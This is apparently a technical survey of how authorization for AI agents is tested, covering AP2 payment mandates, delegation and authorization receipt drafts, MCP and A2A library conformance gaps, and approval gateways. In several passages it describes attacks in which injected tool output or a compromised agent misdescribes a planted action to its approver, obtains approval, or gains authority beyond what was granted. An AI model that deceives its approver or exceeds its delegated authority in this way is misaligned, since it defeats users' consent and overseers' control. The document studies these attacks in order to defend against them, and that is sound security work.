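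The main argument against using AP2's code as an oracle is that it has differed from the specification before. Issue 150 in the AP2 repository, *Security Inconsistencies Between Specification and Implementation in Mandate Design*, reported that the code lacked several critical security features described in the specification, including some for signing mandates. That issue and issue 211 both concern version 0.1, which Google has since replaced. But if the suite had taken its expected answers from the sample code at the time, it would have treated the $160 payment for a $120 basket as valid.

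FARIGATE reports a more recent difference, in the code tagged as version 0.2.0. A user can limit the dates on which a payment may happen, but the SDK skips this check if the closed mandate gives no payment date. Under AP2's text, a missing date means immediate payment, which implies that the verifier should compare the current date with the permitted ones, as FARIGATE does. If the current date is not permitted, accepting the payment would be a false accept under the most natural reading of the text.

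The suite uses a different commit from the one that FARIGATE examined, so the SDK's behavior may have changed. If it has not, a core vector of this kind would mark FARIGATE's answer wrong. Good Meta could move the case to the hardening group, but only after noticing that the SDK was too lenient. The site's claim that a verifier faithful to the specification will not match the hardening checks is true only where the SDK and the specification agree.

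A less important difference is how verifiers handle extra data that matches nothing in the signed mandate. The SDK silently drops the data, while FARIGATE rejects the whole mandate. Dropping it is safe as long as no later program reads it. A suite that required either behavior would fail some verifiers that have no security fault.

### Answers from the text

Many of x509-limbo's expected answers come from the standard. For payments, *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* (Jiang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) takes a more formal approach to AP2 and three other protocols. It works from fixed versions of the specifications, data formats, official examples and code, and records whether these sources make each condition mandatory, make it optional, leave it out, or show it only in the code. An answer from an SDK lacks this information, so a reader can't tell whether the developers were following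 a rule or happened to write the program that way.

For each case, the researchers stated a property before they tested it. A common form is:

∀γ, *i*: Effect(γ) at time *i* ⇒ ∃*j* < *i*: Requirements(γ) at time *j*

Here γ stands for the details that must match, such as the parties, the payment terms and the item. Under the formula, an effect may occur only if its conditions have already been met with the same details. For example, a shop may deliver a service only if someone has already paid for that same service. The choice of γ matters because, if it left out the amount, an approval of $120 would satisfy the requirement for a payment of $160.

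The researchers then used Tamarin, a program that tries to prove such properties for any number of simultaneous sessions, with an attacker who controls the network. If a property fails, Tamarin can produce a sequence of steps that violates it. The researchers traced each failure back to the sources to decide whether the error was in the protocol or in their model. If it was in the protocol, they added the smallest condition that repaired it and ran the proof again.

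Of their 86 cases, 46 were already known or served to calibrate the method, and 40 were new findings. These new findings are inconsistencies in models of four protocols, so 40 is not a count of flaws in AP2 or of working attacks. The researchers supported ten representative findings with demonstrations on real software, checks of SDKs and data formats, or runnable traces. Still, the method can find errors that an SDK-based suite would record as correct, including failures that arise only from retries or from two sessions running at once.

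Modeling AP2 in Tamarin has drawbacks that the suite avoids. People must interpret AP2's documentation to build the model, and two teams could build different models because some passages contradict each other. Tamarin also treats messages as symbols, so a Tamarin model would not reveal that two programs read the same bytes differently. The suite's vectors are complete encoded mandates, which a verifier has to parse before it can check them.

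A third option is to compare verifiers with each other, as researchers did with certificate libraries. There are now at least three besides Google's SDK, from Good Meta, FARIGATE and ar-agents, whose TypeScript version has 88 tests. The comparison would have shown the disagreement about missing payment dates without anyone first deciding the right answer. But it would miss any check that all the verifiers omit, and such shared omissions are likely if each developer models theirs on Google's SDK.

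When FIDO's work changes the specification, Good Meta can quickly produce new answers from a newer SDK, but a changed answer may reflect either a repaired fault or a new one. Someone will have to read the specification to find out which.

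## Delegation and action receipts: test vectors for signed records

AP2's conformance suite covers only payments. Several proposals from 2026 extend signed records to any action an agent might take, such as deleting data or changing a supplier's bank details. Anyone who holds the record and a few trusted keys should be able to check who authorized the action, what limits applied and whether anyone has altered the record. Today the company that runs the agent often keeps the only log, which is weak evidence in a complaint against that company.

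Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes a receipt that the user signs before the agent starts work. Schrock (2026), in *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions*, proposes one showing that a named person approved a single action once. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) and that expire after six months. No IETF working group has adopted either draft, and neither is a standard. The latest version of Nelson's draft, number 10, is dated 13 June 2026 and expires on 15 December. Schrock's draft reached number 12 on 16 August. Its stated goal is the standards track, but the IETF's status page for the previous version listed no publication stream.

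### Fields and checks in the two drafts

Nelson is concerned that the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, may instruct it to do something the user did not agree to. The only record of the user's agreement may be a chat message or a ticked box. Under Nelson's protocol, the operator shows the user its instructions and the proposed limits, and the user signs them. The signed receipt goes into a log that allows only additions, and the agent may not act until the log confirms the entry.

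Schrock's receipt comes later, when an agent wants to do something irreversible. In the draft's example, an agent requests a bank transfer of $2.4 million, and two people have 15 minutes to approve it. The table lists the main fields of each receipt, with Schrock's taken from the July version of the draft (number 6).

| | Delegation receipt | Authorization receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Allowed and denied operations, further prohibitions, start and end times | Type of action, target, exact parameters, issue and expiry times |
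| Context | Hash of the operator's instructions | Who requested the action, the policy and its hash, number of approvals required |
| Identity and use | Identifier computed from the content | One-time random value, record of its use, hash of the previous receipt |
| Evidence | User's public key, signature, copy of the signed text | Approvers' signatures, proof that a log contains the receipt, proof of the approvers' enrolled keys |
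| Optional | Fingerprints of the model and its tools, permitted sources of instructions, parent receipt | The agent's stated reason for asking, reference to the agent's identity |

Nelson's list of permitted operations names an operation and a resource but has no field for an amount, so the required fields offer no standard way to cap a purchase at $200. Before each action, Nelson requires up to 15 checks, and any failure stops the action:

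1. Nobody has revoked the receipt.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The time is within the permitted period.
4. The list of permitted operations includes the action.
5. No prohibition covers the action.
6. If the action runs a program, the program matches its stored hash.
7. The operator's current instructions match their stored hash.
8. The model is the one in use when the user signed.
9. The session's risk score is acceptable.
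10. The receipt is not a replay.
11. The definitions of the agent's tools have not changed.
12. The tool output that triggered the action has not changed.
13. The instruction came from a permitted source.
14. A receipt issued under another receipt permits less than its parent.
15. The user's own roles and permissions have not changed.

Nelson assigns these checks to the agent, so they protect the user only if ordinary code around the language model performs them. Some are also hard to turn into test vectors. For example, check 10 is described in one passage as blocking a receipt only while another check of the same receipt is still running, but in the pseudocode it blocks any second presentation in the same session. A vector that presents a receipt twice in a row therefore has no single expected result.

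The signature check also has two versions. The verifier either rebuilds the signed text from the receipt's fields or uses the copy of the signed text inside the receipt. In the second version, later checks still read the limits from the fields, but the pseudocode doesn't check that the copy and the fields agree. This could allow the same kind of error that null characters caused in 2009. Nelson also describes check 13 as the primary defense against prompt injection, but it runs only if the request includes the source of its instruction.

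An authorization receipt needs six checks, which a verifier can make without a network connection:

1. The action's hash matches the full description of the action.
2. Each approver's signed statement contains that hash and the policy's hash, and names a different approver.
3. Each signature matches a key that belonged to that approver when the request was issued.
4. The requester is not an approver, and enough people approved.
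5. The log contains the receipt, and the log's key signed a summary of its contents.
6. The approvals and the use of the receipt fall within the permitted period.

For check 5, Schrock adds a rule that an empty proof is valid only for a log with one entry. Proving that such a log contains its entry takes no further hashes, but a larger log requires them. Two published vectors test whether verifiers reject empty proofs for larger logs.

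None of the six checks can catch a second use of the same receipt. Catching reuse requires a record of earlier uses, as it does with AP2's mandates, and simultaneous requests make that record harder to keep.

The July abstract described the signer as a "named, accountable human approver", while Schrock's August version refers to an enrolled approver key. The new wording is more accurate because, as the July text itself explained, a receipt proves only which key signed, and an organization's directory has to connect the key to a person.

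### When the verifier gives no clear answer

A correct verifier is little help if the calling program misreads its result, as happened when GnuTLS treated an error number as "true". *An External Verifier Contract for Agent Authorization Decisions* (Kondoju, 2026), another individual draft, sets rules for the calling program (the "host").

The host starts the verifier as a separate process, sends it one JSON request and waits for one verdict. The action may proceed only if the verifier returns a well-formed "allow" in time and exits normally. The host must deny the action if the verifier crashes, returns nothing, returns two verdicts, or adds any text or field that the format does not permit. It must also deny the action if the verifier exits with an error, even after writing "allow". Kondoju recommends a limit of ten seconds, after which the host stops the process and denies the action.

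The suite tests a host by replacing the real verifier with 26 small programs that behave in known ways, which produce 27 tests. Four behave correctly, so a host that denies everything will fail. Twenty break one rule each, for example by returning a valid "allow" after the deadline. The other two test whether the host refuses one-time values it has seen before.

The host must also report why it denied each action, because it could reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. For example, a host fails if it receives an endless stream of output and reports only that the text was unreadable, because it should have enforced a size limit. For tests that involve hanging or flooding, the suite also checks that the host stopped the process.

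Kondoju admits that external tests cannot show whether a host records a one-time value before it acts or just after. The order matters if the host crashes between the two steps, and a portable test suite cannot cause a crash at that moment. The contract also does not protect against a verifier that promptly returns a well-formed but wrong "allow", so the verifier still needs its own tests.

### Test vectors that differ by one change

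*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) tests such a verifier with 11 vectors. The verifier decides whether an agent may connect to an outside tool server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to call tools. Each server publishes a signed statement of the sensitivity level of the data it may handle. The agent's host then makes eight checks, including whether it trusts the signer, whether the signer may vouch for that level, and whether the statement applies to the server's address.

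The first vector is a valid statement, and each of the others changes one thing about it or its setting. For example, one removes the signature, one raises the sensitivity level after signing, and one uses an expired signing key. A verifier should deny nine of the vectors, which include at least one for each of the eight checks. It should accept the last, which tests that a verifier that checks addresses does not reject the correct address.

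A verifier that lacks one of the checks will accept the vector for that check, because the input has no other fault, whereas many frankencerts have several. But one-change vectors do not test combinations of changes, and they cover only the rules that their writer thought of. For example, under Metere's written rules, verifiers ignore unknown fields, but the published schema forbids them. None of the 11 vectors includes an unknown field, so two verifiers could pass them all and still disagree on a record that has one.

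Metere then used a small language model, llama3.2, to generate 27,025 different names of tools that were not on the permitted list and 14,378 different forged statements. The host denied them all, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The host compares tool names exactly, so nearly every name tested the same comparison. The model had no trusted signing key, so no forged statement could get past the signature check to the later checks of sensitivity level and address.

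Metere reports one real flaw, which was in the address check. An earlier version of the verifier did not enforce the list of addresses for which a statement was valid. The smaller suite exposed this flaw because it included correctly signed statements, which could reach that check.

*MutMem V2* (Saidi, 2026) applies signed records to an agent's long-term memory. A record shows which stored memories the agent retrieved, who was allowed to retrieve them, and any authorized change to how much weight a memory carries. Saidi wrote two verifiers that share no code, one in JavaScript for Node.js and one in Python, and they agree on all 72 test vectors.

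The two verifiers must agree on the verdict and on the main reason for each rejection. The format defines 37 reasons for rejecting a retrieval record. The structure of these records is tested by 39 vectors, which include an invalid example for each kind of failure. A verifier that rejected everything for the same reason would fail almost all of these vectors. Other vectors test signatures, revoked keys and the structure of records of changes.

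PCM, Ghosh's protocol for messages between agents, has 187 vectors, which vary more than those in the other two sets. They cover grants of authority, evidence from logs, repeated messages and unusual encodings. Some include the receiver's memory of earlier messages. The expected result is plain acceptance for only 30 vectors and rejection for 110. For another 46, it is a third result, in which the message is authentic but the receiver should treat at least one claim as only the sender's word. The remaining vector is text that the verifier should refuse to read.

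Many of the PCM vectors record earlier disagreements between programs. When Ghosh first compared two separately written verifiers on 879 messages, they disagreed on five. All five contained a number too large for the usual computer format, which one JSON reader treated as infinity and the other refused. Ghosh then added a rule that every verifier must refuse such numbers. Comparing the verifiers exposed a gap in the written rules that vectors based on those rules would not have covered.

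| Suite | Vectors | What they vary | What a verifier must match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-server admission | 11 | One part of a valid statement or its setting | Verdict |
| MutMem V2 | 72 | Structure, signatures, keys and authority | Verdict and main reason |
| PCM | 187 | Evidence, authority, earlier messages and encodings | Verdict and the result of each part |

In all three cases, the person who designed the format also published the tests and the code that passes them, so both may reflect the same misunderstanding. Saidi states that no outside team has repeated the experiments. For the authorization receipts, verifiers in JavaScript, Python and Go give the same results on the published vectors. Because all three verifiers are in one repository, Schrock calls this "a cross-language consistency check, not independent implementations". A company called COSA had announced an independent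 version, but it was unfinished in July. At that time, three required features had no vectors, including the check that a delegate has no more authority than the person who delegated it.

### One amount written two ways

Most of these formats depend on canonicalization, because JSON allows the same data to have different spellings. These two texts describe the same purchase:

```
{"amount": 75, "currency": "USD"}
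{"currency":"USD","amount":75.0}
```

A program that reads either text gets the same amount and currency, but the bytes differ. The hashes therefore differ too, and a signature made for one text fails on the other. Schrock and Ghosh both use the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS), which sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and writes each number in its shortest form. Both texts then become `{"amount":75,"currency":"USD"}`.

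JCS does not change the contents of text fields. In Schrock's example the amount is text ("2400000.00"), so "75.0" and "75.00" would still have different hashes. This mismatch is safe because it can only cause a false reject, but developers need to agree on one way to write amounts.

Canonicalization rules differ between formats. Nelson also requires a single standard encoding for accented letters, which JCS does not. Metere sorts the items in a list, while Nelson keeps them in their original order. A verifier that reuses one format's canonicalization code for another could therefore reject valid signatures.

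Schrock's vectors also test JSON that different programs may read differently, such as text with a repeated field name. Verifiers must reject repeated names, broken characters, numbers outside a fixed range and data nested more than 64 levels deep. But in Schrock's own tests, the program that runs the vectors checks for repeated names, broken characters and deep nesting before it calls the verifier. The verifier package receives already parsed data, so a company that installs only the package must add those three checks itself, even though the package's test results look complete.

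Canonicalization can also be slow. In *A Security Analysis of Verifiable Credential Verification Pipelines*, Fujie and Suzuki (2026) compared three formats for digital credentials. One, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), represents a credential as a graph of linked items, some of them unnamed. In the version they tested, the verifier must give each unnamed item a standard label before checking the signature. Labeling takes a long time if the links make the items hard to tell apart.

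An input of 527 bytes took 13.6 milliseconds to canonicalize, 278 times as long as an ordinary credential of 612 bytes. On the four machines tested, the ratio ranged from 251 to 424. Another input, of 1,196 bytes, took 13.5 seconds on the first machine. The verifier canonicalizes an input before checking its signature, so the sender does not need a valid one. Some legitimate credentials are also slow; on one machine, realistic education credentials took 23 to 34 times as long as a simple one.

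A test that recorded only the verdict would miss this problem, because the verifier may well reject the input eventually. Kondoju's ten-second limit would have stopped the slowest input on three of the four machines, but only after ten seconds of wasted work. Fujie and Suzuki recommend limiting how often the labelling procedure may call itself. Every legitimate credential they tested passed at the lowest setting, and all the attack types failed at settings of 16 or below. Verifiers also need a size limit, because some large inputs need many calls without deep repetition.

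The other two formats, SD-JWT VC and the mobile identity format mdoc, need no canonicalization. An SD-JWT verifier checks the signature on the bytes exactly as they arrived, and AP2's mandates need no canonicalization either. JCS also avoids the W3C format's problem, because it never has to label unnamed items.

The comparison somewhat favors SD-JWT VC and mdoc because Fujie and Suzuki tested the W3C format with existing libraries at their default settings, but wrote their own verifiers for the other two formats, following recommended practice. Existing libraries for those two formats may do worse. Most of the vulnerabilities Yang and colleagues found in JWT libraries could exhaust a server's resources, so avoiding canonicalization removes only one cause of slow verification.

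### What a valid receipt proves

Like any valid signature, a valid receipt proves which key signed the content and that the content has not changed since, provided the verifier already trusts the right keys. Saidi points out that an attacker who could replace both the records and every trusted key could present a different but entirely consistent history.

A valid receipt does not prove that its content is true. In *Actions with Receipts*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built receipts that link a claim in an agent's answer to a passage in a source and to the run that produced the answer. In one test they altered valid receipts in nine ways, such as changing a quotation or the order of events, and the verifier rejected all 144 altered receipts. It accepted all 16 receipts in which the passage shared enough words with the claim but did not support it. Hu and colleagues intended this result because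 they treat the integrity of a receipt and the support for its claim as separate questions. Their better test for support still accepted 7.3% of unsupported claims in an evaluation of 384 pairs.

The link to events is only as reliable as the program that recorded them. Hu and colleagues compute the hash of a run after the agent has answered, so the receipt would still be valid if the recorder had written something false during the run. In Nelson's design, the agent itself signs the log entries about its actions, which makes them the agent's own account. Even an accurate outside recorder can define an event unhelpfully. In Ghosh's tests, two agents truthfully claimed to have reached a website, but the recorder had logged the site's "not found" reply as a failure, and the verifier rejected both messages.

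An authorization receipt also doesn't always prove that the action depended on the approval. Schrock prefers that the system carrying out the action, such as the bank's payment system, verify the approval first and refuse to act without it. But the draft also allows actions to proceed regardless of approval, with receipts used only for later audit. In that arrangement, a valid receipt proves only that someone approved the action. Schrock requires each receipt to state which arrangement applies, but in July the reference implementation did not yet write that field.

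Receipts are also weak evidence that no record is missing. MutMem V2 requires 13 objects in every retrieval record plus 5 for each memory retrieved, so a record of three memories must contain 28 objects. A verifier can detect that one of them is missing, but not that someone has withheld the whole record. Nelson's log includes the hash of each entry in the next, which reveals a deletion from the middle. Nelson acknowledges that this does not reveal whether someone has removed the newest entries or shown different logs to different people, and recommends a second log that outsiders monitor.

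Schrock notes that if policy requires approval for a type of action, an action of that type without a receipt means that someone bypassed the control. An auditor needs a separate list of what took place to find such an action, such as the bank's own record of transfers.

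## Conformance tests of agent protocol libraries

Agents commonly reach outside software through two general-purpose protocols. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the application that runs the agent gets a list of tools from a server, lets the model choose one and sends the call to the server. With Agent2Agent (A2A), one agent finds another through its "agent card", a file in which the other agent describes itself, and sends it a task. Most developers install an official library instead of writing the protocol code themselves, so any check the library lacks is also missing from the programs built on it unless their developers add it.

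Developers rely on MCP's libraries to reject malformed messages, stay within the capabilities each side has declared, and handle access tokens. Authorization was optional in the November 2025 revision (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization*, 2025). The current text (Model Context Protocol, 2026) requires servers to check that each token was issued for them. A2A's libraries authenticate the immediate caller, but signing the agent card is optional. Zheng and Zhang (2026) point out in *AgentRFC* that A2A has no rule on how much authority an agent may pass on, when the user must consent, or when credentials expire.

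Zheng and Zhang's AgentRFC, published in March 2026, modeled individual protocols and five combinations of them. In June, they and three colleagues extended the work to more combinations and to the libraries of five protocols (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*). Later in 2026, a different team described a tool for testing MCP libraries (Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPGuard*).

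| | Zheng and Zhang, March | Zheng and colleagues, June | Sun, Liu and colleagues, later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the expected behavior | 11 security principles, including one for combinations, linked to protocol text where it exists | The same kind of principles, with more conditions for combinations | MCP's data schema and written rules |
| Software tested | MCP and A2A libraries, MCP reference servers | Libraries for five protocols, three MCP reference servers | MCP's Python and TypeScript libraries |
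| Tests | 42 | 80 | 254 field constraints and 485 written rules to compare with the code |
| Findings | 33 failed checks in the models, and 20 more in combinations; most library results withheld | 35 failed checks in the models, and 30 more in combinations | 13 gaps in Python, 19 in TypeScript |
| Maintainers' response | None reported | None reported | Reproduced and confirmed the findings |

The repair for each finding depends on whether a library breaks a written rule, the specification has no rule, or connecting two protocols removes a guarantee even though each follows its own rules.

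### From a clause to a test

Zheng and Zhang began by collecting sentences with keywords such as MUST and SHOULD, as the RFC-guided certificate tests did. For MCP, they took 37 clauses from eight documents. They recorded who acts in each clause, what triggers the action and how strong the requirement is. A program then translated these records into TLA+, a language for describing a system as a set of states and the steps between them.

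The 11 principles become conditions that must hold in every state. For delegation, the condition is

delegation[*A*][*B*] ⊆ original[*A*]

where original[*A*] is the authority that agent *A* was first given and delegation[*A*][*B*] is what *A* has passed to agent *B*. This is the rule in Asor's draft that authority may only shrink. A program called TLC tries every possible sequence of steps in a small version of the system, with two or three agents. If a sequence breaks the condition, TLC outputs the steps that led there. An adapter turns them into calls to a real library, and the test checks whether the library ends up in the same forbidden state.

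A model can also be wrong, so the researchers use separate labels for failures that the model introduced and failures that depend on an ambiguous sentence. They also mark whether each principle is a MUST in the protocol, a recommendation, or only their own idea of good practice. Readers need that label to interpret the totals. For example, all five protocols in the study fail the principle that every operation must have an audit record, but none of them requires one.

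The June study reports results for named library versions. Zheng and colleagues write that implementation tests confirmed 12 of the 35 failed checks, although their summary by library marks 20 checks as failing in both the model and the software. Some of the 80 tests ran the library, while others only read its source to confirm that it had no function for a given check. Reading the source provides reasonable evidence that a function is absent but does not show what a finished application would do.

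### When a library breaks a written rule

MCP's specification consists of prose and a machine-readable schema. MCPGuard compares the schema with the library's data definitions, then tests each constraint the library seems to lack by giving it a value that violates that constraint. For example, the schema limits one priority setting to numbers from 0 to 1, but the Python library accepted any number. In another case, the schema requires a field, but the library filled in a default when it was missing, so later code could not tell that the sender had left it out.

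The prose rules are harder to compare. MCPGuard picks out the functions that seem relevant to a rule and prompts a language model three times to determine whether they omit a check. For about 30% of the rules, it found no relevant code and drew no conclusion. A suspected gap counts only if a review of the surrounding code and, where possible, a test confirm it. Of the 39 gaps suspected from the prose rules, 5 were confirmed, compared with 27 of 44 from the schema. One false alarm occurred because the function the model examined had no check, but an outer layer had already rejected the message.

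Seven gaps occur in both libraries, so the 32 findings are 25 different gaps. Most are minor. Of the 27 findings from the schema, 21 concern the format of web addresses, address templates or encoded data, and a malformed address does harm only if later code displays or opens it. Failing to enforce what the other side supports could matter more. An MCP server can ask the user for information through a form or by sending them to a web page, and a client may accept only forms. In Sun, Liu and colleagues' example, the library checked that the client accepted such requests, but not which of the two types it accepted.

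Both libraries passed all 42 checks that MCP's official conformance suite ran on them. The suite exposed none of the 32 findings, mainly because most of the messages it sends are valid. Certificate libraries' tests had the same weakness in 2014. A test client built on the library may also refuse to send invalid messages, so they never reach the server. Arcade's *Rules Are Not Suggestions*, a vendor's slides for a 2026 developers' meeting, adds that the suite's authorization tests covered clients but not servers. The project uses the suite's results to rank its libraries. Model Context Protocol's ranking rules require a 100% pass rate for the top tier and 80% for the second, not counting tests marked as pending or skipped.

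Sun, Liu and colleagues sent malformed addresses to 32 public MCP servers to see whether the gaps appear in real services. All 32 accepted them in the descriptive data exchanged at the start of a connection. Of the 21 that could handle a request for a resource with a malformed address, 15 rejected it, so many developers had added the check or inherited it from elsewhere. The test cannot prove that the library caused the 32 acceptances, an objection the researchers also raise to testing servers from outside.

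*Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) reports a more serious violation. MCP allows a client to send a server only tokens issued by that server's own authorization service. The Python library checked only that a token existed and had not expired, so it could send one server a token meant for another. The maintainers gave the report their highest priority.

Yang, Bai and Lu used static analysis and a language model to compare ten official libraries with 275 clauses and counted about 1,270 omissions. People who checked a sample agreed with 86% of them. The tool then labelled all but five of the 1,270 as exploitable, which suggests that this step filtered out very little. In one example, the Python library did not automatically send a notice that servers SHOULD send when their tools change. The researchers assume a malicious server, but such a server could suppress the notice whatever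 its library did. They reported 26 cases, and maintainers acknowledged 20 and invited them to contribute tests to the official suite.

It isn't always clear that the library is what violates the protocol. MCP requires servers to sanitize their tools' output, meaning remove anything harmful from it. The Python library does no sanitizing, which Zheng and colleagues call a direct violation. But the requirement applies to servers, and a library that passes along ordinary language has no simple way to tell a harmful instruction from a harmless one. MCPGuard's review checks whether a rule is the library's responsibility before reporting a gap, which seems fairer.

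All these results are for older revisions. The latest version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026, according to *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026). The Agentic AI Foundation says this version removes sessions, strengthens authorization and deprecates the feature that contained the unchecked priority setting. The June study found that closing an MCP session did not revoke its credentials. Testers would have to restate that check for a protocol without sessions.

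### When there is no rule to break

*A2ABreak* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) looks only for rules missing from the A2A 1.0 specification. It assumes that everyone using the protocol follows every requirement and turns on every optional safeguard, so any remaining harm must come from the specification. It identifies 11 missing rules.

An A2A agent can remember earlier exchanges with a client under a context identifier. The specification ties each task to the client that created it but does not do the same for contexts. An agent can therefore follow every rule in the specification and still let one customer's client add to another customer's conversation and receive answers based on it. The intruding client must know the conversation's context identifier, which limits the danger if identifiers are hard to guess.

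No conformance suite can detect this gap, because the specification has no rule that determines the expected result. An agent conforms whether it admits or refuses the second customer. Testing more of the specification would not help. Model Context Protocol's *Conformance tests required for final SEPs* calls for a file that links every requirement in a proposed change to a test or to a reason for having none. The file would show which written rules lack tests, but it would not reveal a missing rule. Comparing libraries would help only if some developers had added the check on their own initiative.

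The tester therefore needs a standard from outside the list of requirements. Zheng and Zhang use their own principles, so they can find gaps that a protocol's designers never considered, but the designers can reply that they never promised the properties those principles require. Lotfi and colleagues count a gap only if it defeats a security goal stated in the specification itself. Their findings are harder to dismiss, but their method excludes any goal the designers forgot to state.

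Proving that a rule is missing is also difficult, because the rule could be anywhere in the document. Lotfi and colleagues used language models to turn the specification into a state model with 37 states and 76 transitions and to search it for gaps. This produced 17 candidates, of which an automated check accepted 16. Reviewing those 16 by hand, the researchers found that one was a duplicate and that existing rules already prevented four. A language model that worked without the state model proposed nine gaps from the specification, and all nine failed the same checks.

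Lotfi and colleagues propose that an agent tie each context to the client that created it and refuse everyone else unless the owner agrees to share. They also point out that A2A identifies only the immediate caller, so the last agent in a chain cannot tell who made the original request. To fix this, they propose a signed token that identifies the original requester and the chain of delegation, along with credentials that work only for their intended holder and recipient. They also want outside parties to vouch for the skills that an agent claims on its card. In their formal models of these three cases, each security condition failed under the current rules and held once they added the proposed rule.

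They reported the two most severe gaps, which concern contexts and chains, to A2A's maintainers. The project's steering committee has replied and is working with them on the specification. If the committee adopts the rule on contexts, an ordinary test vector could check that an agent refuses when one client tries to use another's context.

### When two protocols meet

Suppose one protocol requires the user's consent before a sensitive operation and another has no mechanism for consent. A bridge, a program that connects the two, can send the operation through the second protocol without the user's consent. Both protocols have worked as written, but the user has lost a protection the first one provided. Testing each library separately would not reveal this.

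Zheng and colleagues modeled eight combinations, including MCP with A2A and one MCP server behind another, and found that 30 of 43 security conditions failed. In their main example, text returned by an MCP tool reaches a bridge that assigns work to A2A agents, and an agent ends up with more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's audit records cover the bridge. This example is less clear-cut than the one about consent because MCP's library already let unsafe text through and A2A had no limit on delegation, so fixing either flaw might prevent the escalation.

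The evidence for these failures comes mostly from models. The protocols do not define bridges, so the researchers had to design them. A counterexample shows that the specifications permit a failure, but it does not show that any product fails that way. Only 9 of the 80 implementation tests covered combinations. Four of those nine relied on source code or data types without running the combination, and none of the nine connected MCP to A2A.

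A tester who finds such a failure may have nobody to report it to. For four of the protocols, Zheng and colleagues recorded who was supposed to enforce each control and whether the library did so. They found 32 gaps. In 18 of them, the specification named a responsible party but the library provided no mechanism for enforcing the control. No protocol named a party responsible for the bridges.

They propose that every bridge have a contract listing which data, credentials and tools it may use and what it may pass on. In their models, a bridge can read a local file and send the contents elsewhere only if its contract grants both rights. The contract would give testers an expected result for the combination, which neither protocol now supplies. Someone would still have to be responsible for the contract, since the bridge is often part of an application a company builds for itself.

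## Valid authorization, wrong action: approval, replay and revocation

A single system, like a bridge between protocols, can fail even though every part works as written. Every signature can be valid and the verifier can follow all its rules, yet the agent does something the user never authorized. The user may have approved a misleading description, the permission may already be used up or withdrawn, or the agent may be carrying out a stranger's request. Testers can't detect these failures from a single credential, so they need sequences of events and an independent record of what happened.

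### When an approval counts as a second factor

Many agents pause for approval before they send money or delete files, and vendors often liken the pause to the second factor in a login, such as a code on the user's phone. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for that comparison. Someone who controls the agent must not be able to produce the approval, and the approval must be tied to the exact action that runs. A "yes" typed in the agent's own chat fails the first condition, because a compromised agent can write to that chat. A one-time code fails the second, because it isn't tied to any specific action. European payment rules already require this link, so the payer's code must stop working if the amount or the payee changes.

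The researchers tested a Microsoft approval protocol, AP2's reference code, and the forms MCP servers use to ask users questions. They tested AP2's code at the same commit that supplies the answers in Good Meta's suite. It withstood every attempt to get around the signed amount or payee. AP2's sample approval card is weaker because it shows a name the merchant chose, while the mandate restricts payment by the merchant's identifier, so two payees can look alike. Microsoft's protocol hashes the whole action and won't run it if anything changes.

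MCP's forms did worst, though they weren't designed to tie an approval to an action. They showed identical questions for payments of 10 and 10,000 to different accounts, and both payments went through after the answer "accept". MCP's specification already directs developers to use a web page for sensitive requests.

The team also audited ten runtimes, the programs that run an agent and pause it for approval. They could measure the link between approval and action in eight approval mechanisms. Three ran only what the user had approved, and one resisted everything except tampering with its stored sessions. In the other four, the action could change after approval. Five mechanisms ran an approved action twice if someone restored an earlier saved state. These results describe the mechanisms as documented, and a careful developer can close several of the gaps. A tester has to approve an action,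 change something afterwards, and see what runs to find these gaps.

### A trusted description of the action

As a reference defense, Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU, which runs on a separate machine from the agent. An action that needs approval goes through five steps:

1. The gateway rewrites the agent's tool call in a standard form and hashes it.
2. It builds an approval card from that form and shows it on the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a box marked as untrusted.
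3. A key on the phone signs the hash.
4. The gateway checks the signature and marks the approval as used.
5. It runs its own stored copy of the call, and refuses if the agent has sent a different version.

A test of the card's contribution used AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, and combined users' tasks with 26 planted tasks to make 609 pairs. In each pair, the agent requested the planted action but described it as the one the user wanted. The attack succeeded in 54% of cases when the approver saw the agent's description (95% interval 42% to 65%) and in 3% when the approver saw the trusted card (0% to 11%). The successes with the card were all actions that the policy allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

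The approver in this experiment was a program, not a person. It compared the card with the gateway's own description of the action the task required. The researchers call this circular and treat the result as an upper bound. The 0.03 rate therefore shows that the card contains enough information to expose a false description, but not that people would notice. When the program instead treated whatever the agent wrote as true, the card made no difference, and the rate was again 0.54. Removing the agent's explanation from the card cut the rate to 0.05.

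Some products already let a language model approve actions, so the researchers also tested 15 models from nine vendors on 23 harmful requests and 11 harmless ones. The models refused 30% of the harmful requests when they saw the agent's description and 98% when they saw the card. They also refused 16% of the harmless requests when they saw the card, but none when they saw the description. Most of these false refusals were complaints about the researchers' placeholder text in the messages, and without them the rate would be about 2%.

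Showing the card on a phone instead of the agent's own machine made no measurable difference, though no experiment involved tampering with that machine's display. An agent that kept asking got approval from a simulated person in 45% to 60% of trials, even with limits on the number of requests.

The team used Tamarin, the tool that Jiang and colleagues applied to payment protocols, to prove that ASU runs only what the user approved. The proof assumes that the user decides from the card and not from the agent's explanation, that only the user can register the first key, and that the page on the phone shows the card that matches what the key signs. When the researchers dropped any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack. The approver that relied on the agent's text violated the first assumption, so its failure does not contradict the proof.

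### One permission, used twice

Even an exact approval can fail if the verifier checks it at the wrong moment. The table shows two ways a $75 purchase can go wrong, although each credential was valid when the verifier checked it.

| | Permission used twice | Permission withdrawn in between |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | The user confirms one purchase. The agent pays, but the shop's reply never arrives. | The verifier finds the user's approval valid. The user then withdraws it. |
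| Step 2 | The agent asks again, receives a new token and pays a second time. | The shop charges the card because of the earlier check. |

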